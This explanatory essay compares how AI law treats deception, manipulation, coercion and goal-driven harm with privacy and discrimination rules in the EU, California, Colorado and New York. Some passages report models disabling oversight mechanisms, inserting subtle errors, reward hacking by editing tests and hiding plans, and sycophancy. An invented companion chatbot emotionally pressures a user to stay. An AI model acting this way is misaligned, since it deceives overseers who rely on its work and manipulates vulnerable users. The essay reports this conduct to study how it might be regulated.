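# What AI regulation covers and what it omits: deception, coercion and goal-driven harm compared with privacy and bias

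## What do deception, coercion and goal-driven harm mean, and what kinds of rule exist?

AI regulation is the set of laws, official guidelines and standards that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Its most detailed parts cover personal data and discrimination in matters such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers turned later to systems that mislead people, pressure them, or hurt them while pursuing a goal. They added many rules on these harms in 2025 and 2026, most of them narrower than the rules on data and discrimination. Whether that leaves a real gap depends largely on what "deception", "coercion" and "goal-driven harm" mean, and lawyers, philosophers and engineers use these terms differently.

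### The four harms

*Deception* here means causing someone to hold a false belief, by a false statement, an omission or a misleading design. A shop's chatbot deceives a customer if it tells them they have sixty days to return a coat when the shop allows fourteen. The definition does not require a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples with no false statement, such as wearing a wedding ring when unmarried.

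Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Under the dictionary definition, to deceive someone is to cause them to have a false belief. The traditional philosophical definition adds that the deceiver must do this on purpose. Suppose a woman announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has deceived him under the dictionary definition, but many philosophers would say she merely misled him. Only some laws require intent, so the definition used here does not specify whether deception requires it.

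*Manipulation* means influencing a decision by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, even if every statement made is true. For example, a travel site's assistant might learn from past sales that a certain customer buys more when he is anxious, then show him accurate reports of lost luggage just before offering him insurance. A rule against false statements does not cover that offer. Following the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, distinguish deception, which gives a person's judgment the wrong data, from manipulation, which interferes with how the judgment works. Usage varies, though, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

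A tighter definition of manipulation is hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, each of which misses obvious cases. Theories that require manipulation to be hidden exclude nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. Theories that treat it as trickery exclude peer pressure, and those that treat it as pressure exclude misdirection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work the entry discusses, thinks the law can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. That seems right, but the choice of approximation matters, because a statute that covered only hidden techniques would not stop a chatbot from nagging.

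*Coercion* means pressure by threat, harassment or exploited dependence that leaves a person less free to refuse. A lender's collection bot clearly coerces a borrower if it messages her thirty times a day and threatens to tell her employer about the debt. Other cases are harder because it is less clear what counts as a threat. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, which requires a baseline for "worse off". The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Suppose the bot promises to drop a late fee if the borrower signs a new agreement today. If she owes the fee, this is an offer. If the lender routinely charges fees it has no right to, the proposal is still an offer compared with what would normally happen, but it is a threat compared with what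 morally ought to happen.

Theorists also dispute whether offers and social pressure can coerce, and Kiener warns that the answer may depend on why the question is being asked. For example, a threat to break someone's window is wrongful interference, but it would not excuse the victim for killing a person to prevent the damage. The definition used here is broad, because it includes exploiting someone's dependence.

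*Goal-driven harm* arises because a system pursues an objective, whether its owner chose that objective or it emerged in training. For example, if a video feed's objective is to maximise watch time and a sleepless teenager watches bleak clips the longest, the feed supplies bleaker ones.

Goal-driven harm refers to where a harm came from, while deception, manipulation and coercion refer to how it reached the person, so a single event can fall under several of these terms. The last three also overlap with one another. For example, a man might make it clear that he will withdraw his friendship unless a woman does as he wishes. Philosophers usually classify this "emotional blackmail" as manipulation, but it works by pressure, and some of them distinguish manipulation from coercion only by the amount of pressure. If he is bluffing, he is also deceiving her.

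### Why intent is awkward

In ordinary use, "deceiving" and "manipulating" imply intent. Probably nobody intended to deceive anyone in the case of the coat. The shop and the developer both wanted accurate answers, and the model generated a plausible number.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that this matters because many areas of law make liability depend on a state of mind. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so such a rule might let whoever uses the program escape liability. Their example is a language model that invents crimes, with dates, when someone asks for a list of a person's crimes. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, and it makes no sense to ask whether the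 model did either.

Ayres and Balkin propose two substitutes for subjective standards, both of which courts already use for people and companies. A court can ascribe intention, presuming that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard and ask whether the people who designed and deployed the program took reasonable care, much as it would with a badly designed product. Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards exist chiefly because fear of liability would deter people from legitimate speech, and that a program has no such fear.

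Both substitutes have problems. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds the first one circular as it appears in EU law. If a developer counts as having intended any outcome that was foreseeable, the word "intent" adds nothing. The second, a standard of reasonable care, doesn't cover acts that are wrong because of their purpose, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out. For example, competition law often prohibits conduct meant to drive a rival out of business, so whether a price cut is lawful can depend on its purpose. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a middle course by proposing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

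Engineers have mostly avoided the problem. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects. An output is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. This definition separates deception from hallucination, in which a system fabricates content because it lacks knowledge. A made-up citation is an error, but it becomes deception when the pattern recurs, grows more likely the more it benefits the system, and measurably changes what people do.

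The narrower definition is useful for testing models, although its condition about the system's "own" belief brings back some of the mental vocabulary that the definition was meant to avoid. It is less useful to the customer with the coat, who has lost money either way. The broader definition covers her because it counts anything that causes a false belief as deception.

### Chosen objectives and unchosen behaviour

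Sometimes the harm comes from an objective that a company chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how recommender systems, the software that selects videos or posts, can have an incentive to change users' behavior. More predictable users are easier to keep engaged, so a system whose objective is engagement can gain by making users more predictable. A regulator can at least find the person who set that objective and order a different one.

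At other times nobody chose the behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reviews experiments on models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their work in scenarios where openness would have hindered the task, although no one had trained them to deceive. A related behaviour is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measure used to train or judge a system without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes reward hacking of tests, and learning to hide plans for it, in the growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities.

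Starace and colleagues go further and write that no reward signal encouraged the deception they describe. That is hard to be sure of, because Chen and colleagues trace deceptive tendencies to training incentives, including badly specified rewards. The deception was unintended, but it may still result from how developers chose to train the model.

Many commercial cases probably fall between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones hold users longest. The company chose the objective, but the algorithm found the methods, which may be ones that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in a similar way when developers reward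 answers that people like, because people like flattery.

Philosophers can respond to the algorithm case by dropping the requirement of intent, by keeping it and denying that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or by blaming a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulation. The last option looks the most workable for legal purposes, because courts have long judged whether people took enough care.

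### Six kinds of rule

Suppose a legislature wants to do something about the late-night video feed. It has roughly six tools, and real statutes often combine them.

The bluntest kind of rule is an *outright ban*, which forbids a practice by name or description. Any practice outside its wording stays legal unless another rule applies. A *general clause* sets a broad standard, and agencies and courts decide case by case what it covers. American consumer law, for instance, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Such a clause can cover products that legislators didn't foresee, but companies may not learn what it prohibits until someone has already violated it.

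A *disclosure duty* allows the feed to keep running but requires the company to tell users something about it, such as that an algorithm selects the clips. The duty to reveal that a chatbot is not human is another example. Disclosure can correct a false belief, but it does much less to protect people from pressure, because a person can know what is happening to her and still give in.

A *risk-assessment duty* requires a company to look for possible harms, write them down and reduce them. The EU's Digital Services Act places such a duty on the largest online platforms. This kind of rule suits behaviour that nobody chose, because the company has to look for it, but the rule relies heavily on the company's candour.

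The remaining two tools rely on the affected person to act. An *individual right* lets her demand something, such as a copy of her data or a feed that does not use it. She has to know that there is something to demand, and people under hidden influence often don't. *Liability after harm* lets her sue for compensation. The prospect of paying compensation may make companies more careful beforehand, and Ayres and Balkin's product-liability approach depends on this effect.

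### Five questions to ask of any rule

Two laws of the same kind can still differ enormously in reach. Five questions bring most of the differences out:

1. Which interest does the rule protect? It might be privacy, equal treatment, money, health, or the freedom to make up one's own mind.
2. What triggers it? Some rules apply as soon as a company handles a certain type of data, others only when a particular technique or injury appears.
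3. Whom does it bind? It may be the *provider*, the company that develops or markets an AI system, or the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.
4. What must someone prove? Intent is the most demanding answer. Parts of discrimination law ask only for *disparate impact*, meaning that a rule or tool disadvantages a protected group in its results, whether or not anyone intended it.
5. Who enforces it? A regulator with a large staff and an individual with a lawyer will bring different cases.

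The choice of trigger matters. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is present in every attempt at manipulation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards, while others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them on a question of policy, finance or health. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with some of the chat group and gave it only the goal with the rest.

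How often manipulative tactics were used did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The measure of change is rough because it also picks up honest persuasion. Even so, a law based on techniques could well cover different systems from one based on results. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires a result, namely significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely.

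### An invented case: the companion app

A company sells a *companion chatbot*, a conversational AI system that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with its user. The app's character is called Juno. The company's main target is daily minutes per user, and it tunes the model towards replies that keep people talking. Dana, an adult with a monthly subscription, has chatted with Juno every evening for half a year, often about her divorce. One night she types that she is going to delete the app, and Juno replies that it will be lonely if she leaves. Nobody at the company wrote that reply or asked for one like it. Dana stays for another hour, and her subscription renews at the end of the month.

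## How do the rules on privacy and discrimination work?

The company that runs Juno holds six months of Dana's conversations, many of them about her divorce. If she lives in the European Union, detailed rules govern what the company does with them, even if Juno never harms her. If she applies for a job and software ranks her CV, other rules bind the employer and the firm that sold the software. The complaint that the law neglects deception and manipulation rests on a comparison with these rules, but several of them do not apply yet and regulators rarely enforce some of the others.

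### Personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, prohibits a company from processing personal data unless it has one of six *lawful bases*: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Processing means almost anything done with the data, including storing it. Juno's company could rely on its contract with Dana to keep the conversations that the app needs to answer her. It would struggle to use the contract to justify working out which replies keep divorced people talking, so it would probably claim a legitimate interest or ask for consent. If Dana mentions her antidepressants, the company is also handling health data, which requires a further justification such as her explicit consent.

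A company that plans to process personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and how the company will address them. If the risk remains high, the company must consult the national data protection authority before going ahead.

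Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

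The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a clerk between the software and the customer. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores while the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that the person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

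Violating people's rights under the GDPR can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for skipping an impact assessment is half that. Actual fines for automated decisions tend to be much smaller. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated refusals to people who applied for credit cards. The same year, Italy's authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Replika is much like Juno, but the Italian findings concerned the lawful basis for using people's data, the privacy notice and the lack of age checks, not whether the chatbot put emotional pressure on its users.

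### California's version

California's regulations on *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) include some of the same ideas and take effect on 1 January 2027. ADMT is software that uses personal data to make or shape decisions about people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for a privacy professionals' association, compares these regulations with Colorado's new act, which takes effect on the same day.

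Suppose a large Californian lender lets a model approve or refuse loans with no human involved. Before it collects an applicant's data, the lender must give her a prominent notice that describes how the system works, which categories of her information affect the output and what will happen if she opts out. It must either let her opt out and decide her application some other way, or let her appeal the decision to a person with the authority to overturn it. If she asks, the lender must also tell her how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how the lender used that output. It may not retaliate against her for exercising any of these rights.

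The rules bind only businesses that meet at least one of roughly these thresholds: $28 million in annual revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. An employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal for a hiring tool if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

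The biggest limit on California's rules is that they apply only where the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A lender can therefore avoid the regulations by employing such a person. That might be good for borrowers if she really reviews each case. But if she has four hundred files to clear in a day, she may have the training and the authority but not the time, and a borrower has little chance of finding that out. The SCHUFA ruling is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score.

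### Unequal results

Privacy rules mostly govern procedure, so a lender can follow all of them and still refuse women far more often than men. Discrimination law deals with results like this. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law by imposing a requirement that looks neutral but shuts out Black applicants, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this rule against disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. EU law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination.

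An American case has three steps, none of which requires proof of intent on the part of the employer or its software. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

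For the first step there is a rule of thumb from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Say that screening software passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men:

- Selection rate for women: 30 / 100 = 0.30
- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
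- Impact ratio: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Since 0.6 is below 0.8, the software fails the test. It would have had to pass 40 women to meet it.

The ratio alone can mislead when the numbers are small. If the software passes 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is again 0.6, but a gap like that often arises by chance, so courts also look at statistical significance. With 100 people in each group, the overall pass rate is 0.4 and the standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.069. The gap of 0.20 is 2.9 times the standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. With ten people in each group, the standard error rises to 0.22, and the gap is only 0.9 times that. If the ratio is low and the gap is statistically significant, the employer must justify the software, but these figures alone don't make it illegal.

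New York City has required this calculation for automated hiring tools since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although publishing it gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

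Few employers seem to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only when the tool's output outweighs or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received only two in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

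### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "high-risk" uses of AI for which companies must look for bias before anyone complains. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

The provider has most of the duties. It must train and test the system on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will assess, and examine that data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, understand its limits, and override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it.

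Some deployers must also write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong for those people and what they will do if it does. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover private employers that use AI to sort CVs.

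Testing for bias can bring a company into conflict with privacy law. To find out whether a tool disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin, the company needs to know the ethnic origin of the people in the test data, and the GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems, who could use this data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems. The exception applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, nobody outside the company has access to the sensitive data, and the company deletes it once it has corrected the bias.

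The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. So as of December 2026, no employer in Europe has to meet the act's requirements on training data or human oversight.

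The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. These are real difficulties, since a provider can hardly show that its data is "sufficiently representative" before anyone has agreed how to measure that. The Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the demands without reducing them.

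She understates one effect of the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the European Union has clarified that the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A firm that sells its first CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years. The effect depends on how often firms make significant changes. Companies that update their models every few months will lose the exemption quickly, while a small vendor with a stable product may have a good reason not to change it.

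### Colorado's retreat

Colorado was the first American state to pass a comprehensive law of this type. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, housing and lending. They also had to run risk-management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and tell consumers about their systems, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Industry objected, and Governor Jared Polis also had reservations. The legislature delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

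On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. xAI argued mainly on free speech grounds, saying the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views (National Law Review, 2026). Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This was the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law under an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025.

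All three parties, including the state, asked the court to pause the case, partly because the legislature might replace the law, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order protects companies from investigation and penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The order did not decide any of xAI's constitutional arguments, and the court may never decide them because the law xAI challenged is about to be replaced.

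Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. The repeal of the 2024 act is dated 1 January 2027, six months after that act's starting date, so the old duties may have been formally in force since the summer, although many accounts say the act never took effect. Nobody has enforced them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports in *Colorado's AI Landscape* that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce them while the new law was pending.

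The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments. No company in Colorado will have to go looking for bias under it. What remains is mostly a set of rights for a person who has already received a bad decision. Suppose a landlord's software scores Dana's rental application and the landlord turns her down:

1. Before the decision, the landlord must have told her that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
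2. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must explain the decision in plain language, including the part the software played.
3. She can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores.
4. She can ask for a trained person with authority to override the decision to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

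Developers must also give deployers documentation on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The act goes further than California's rules in some respects. It has no size threshold, it covers insurance and essential public services, and it applies even when software only "materially influences" a human's decision. Developers and deployers can also still be liable under ordinary discrimination law for a decision that the software influenced, and a contract cannot shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner.

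Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Much now depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. His office published a first draft in August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The hardest question is when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision matched it. The company can rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says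 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply to a careful reviewer who saw the output but reached the same conclusion on her own.

He is right about the logic, but the presumption still seems sensible, because the company has the evidence of what its reviewer did and the rejected tenant has none. Consumer groups think the draft is too soft. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility, EPIC reports. Businesses have some reassurance from a letter, quoted by Crenshaw, in which the attorney general's department promises to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. He complains that this promise binds nobody.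 It also makes intent a factor in enforcement, although the law does not require intent.

### Pressure from above

US federal policy has turned against disparate impact more generally. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

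An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and people can still sue without the government's help. The best-known AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. The case is far from over. Private lawsuits are also a poor substitute for agency enforcement in one important respect, because rejected applicants see only their own results, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can demand the figures for all applicants.

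The GDPR may also change, since the Commission proposed a separate omnibus on data protection in November 2025. According to Rijo, one new provision would confirm legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI systems, and another would allow leftover sensitive data in training sets. Information would no longer count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it, a change that partly follows a 2025 court ruling. The proposal would also reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. As of October 2026, Parliament and the member states' governments had not begun to negotiate a joint text, so the existing GDPR still applied.

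### Why these rules can work at all

Despite their delays and gaps, these rules can be enforced when someone wants to enforce them, partly because they concern an identifiable person. For example, a bank that refuses a woman's application has a file under her name, so she can ask to see it and a regulator can check the bank's answer. This works less well for bias, which one applicant can't see from her own case.

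Discrimination law relies on an outcome that an auditor can count. The auditor can work out that a hiring model passed 30% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.6, without seeing inside the model or deciding what it intended. People use the same ratio when they argue about whether 0.8 is the right threshold and whether the employer has a good excuse.

The third requirement is a named authority with the power to act, such as Hamburg's data protection authority or Colorado's attorney general. New York's experience suggests that naming an authority is not enough if it waits for complaints from people who cannot know they have grounds to complain. Still, the Comptroller could measure that failure only because the city had assigned the duty to a particular agency.

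These rules don't fit Juno's plea to Dana well. Dana is identifiable, and her file is extensive. But the company did not refuse her anything, and there is no accepted ratio for how much pressure a lonely person should have to withstand before she can close an app. Colorado's new act excludes advertising, product recommendations and content moderation. It also excludes conversational software if nobody intends or markets it for decisions about matters such as jobs or loans and its terms forbid that use. Juno's company can meet both conditions without changing what Juno says, and the state has had to deal with chatbots in a separate law.

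## How uneven is the coverage, and how did it come about?

The claim that AI policy protects privacy and equality but neglects deception is partly quantitative, and several teams have done the counts. They started with ethics guidelines, the mostly voluntary statements of principle that companies, governments and professional bodies published in large numbers after 2016. Their later counts of laws and bills gave a different result.

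### The ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. One researcher tagged every relevant passage without a fixed list of topics, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 documents and privacy in 47. Neither honesty nor freedom from manipulation was among the eleven principles.

Transparency, the most common principle in the guidelines, appeared in 73 documents. It included disclosure, and about ten documents applied it to people's interactions with AI systems. But Jobin and colleagues mention manipulation only once, as something people should be free from, and cite a single document for it, the guidelines of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The guidelines usually described harm as discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury, and few mentioned psychological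 or emotional harm.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, applied a stricter test to 21 prominent guidelines. Unless a guideline was very short, he counted a topic only if the text discussed it for at least a paragraph. He counted privacy, fairness and accountability in 17 guidelines each, and human autonomy in seven. He was astonished that hardly any guideline discussed automated propaganda, deepfakes or political microtargeting.

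The exact percentages depend heavily on which documents a team picks. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that privacy appears in 56% of the documents Jobin and colleagues read, but in 97% of the 36 that Fjeld and colleagues studied. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. They started with 17 principles from earlier reviews, which did not include honesty. They revised the list as they read, and the final version includes truthfulness. Some of the apparent gap on deception may therefore have come from the reviewers' categories rather than the guidelines.

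### Counting federal documents

The best source for counting laws is AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, executive orders and standards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains it. In 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative began sorting the archive by type of risk, using a language model to read the documents.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the results to examine 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted. The last major activity on each fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, the model decided whether a document did not mention it, mentioned it briefly or covered it in detail. Detailed coverage usually meant at least a paragraph setting out specific measures. These are the results for the risks most relevant here, with system security,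 the most common of all, for comparison:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
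| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |

Fraud and manipulation come up nearly twice as often as discrimination, and more documents cover them in detail than cover privacy in detail, so the simple version of the claim is wrong on these figures.

However, the fraud category concerns people who use AI to cheat or hurt others, for example by impersonating someone for money, blackmailing them or making humiliating sexual images of them. Juno's plea to Dana doesn't belong there, because no swindler is involved. The nearest category is overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on an AI system, and only 24 documents cover it in detail. If Juno had picked up a harmful goal in training, the relevant category would be AI pursuing its own goals, which ten documents cover in detail. No category deals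 specifically with a company that tunes its product to keep people using it.

Coverage of deception in federal documents depends largely on who is responsible for it. Legislators and officials have written a good deal about criminals who use AI, but much less about ordinary products that mislead or pressure their users.

The coding is rough. In the pilot, summarised in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to record a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. In an earlier version of its *AI Governance Map*, the group said it could not rely on the count for "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the term. By March 2026 the project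 had grown to more than 1,000 documents, most of them American, but a systematic check of the coding was still under way, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. These errors probably don't explain the gap between 160 documents on fraud and 87 on discrimination, but they could explain the gap between 91 on false information and 87 on discrimination.

A bigger problem is that AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but aren't specifically about it. Title VII, for example, applies to hiring algorithms but isn't counted, and neither is the federal ban on deceptive business practices. As a result, the table understates how much law there is on both discrimination and deception. Hung and colleagues therefore treat a low count as a reason to investigate a risk, not as proof that nobody regulates it.

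This method also wouldn't work well for the EU, which has put most of its AI rules into one very long act. A count of documents would give that act the same weight as a two-page bill.

### The surge in state bills

The federal figures stop in January 2026 and leave out the states, where legislators have been much busier. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. State laws on deceptive content have mostly dealt with deepfakes in election campaigns and pornography, so they too address people who use AI against someone else. More than half the states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it, and nearly all prohibit intimate deepfakes made without the person's consent.

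In 2026 chatbots became a major subject of legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from an earlier count of nearly 100. The forum, a think tank in Washington, sorts the bills that have advanced by content. Its categories include humanlike or emotional systems, the optimisation of user engagement, and more familiar subjects such as limits on data sharing. One Michigan bill, SB 760, falls under all three and had passed one chamber of the state legislature.

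These bills address some of the harms that the federal documents neglect. The guidelines of 2019 focused mainly on privacy and fairness, but state legislators are now working on a wider range of harms. Policy still largely neglects the risk that systems will develop harmful goals in training, at least at the federal level, where 94% of the documents don't mention it.

However, going by the 2025 totals, only about one AI bill in eight became law, and a legislator can introduce a bill on emotional manipulation knowing that it will probably die in committee.

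### Mentions, duties and enforcement

Even a count restricted to enacted laws would mix very different documents. AGORA includes a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets out a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, because the section names machine learning as a possible research priority. Hung and colleagues give that section the same weight as a major executive order. They also found that, for each of the 24 risks, fewer than half the documents that mentioned it covered it in detail.

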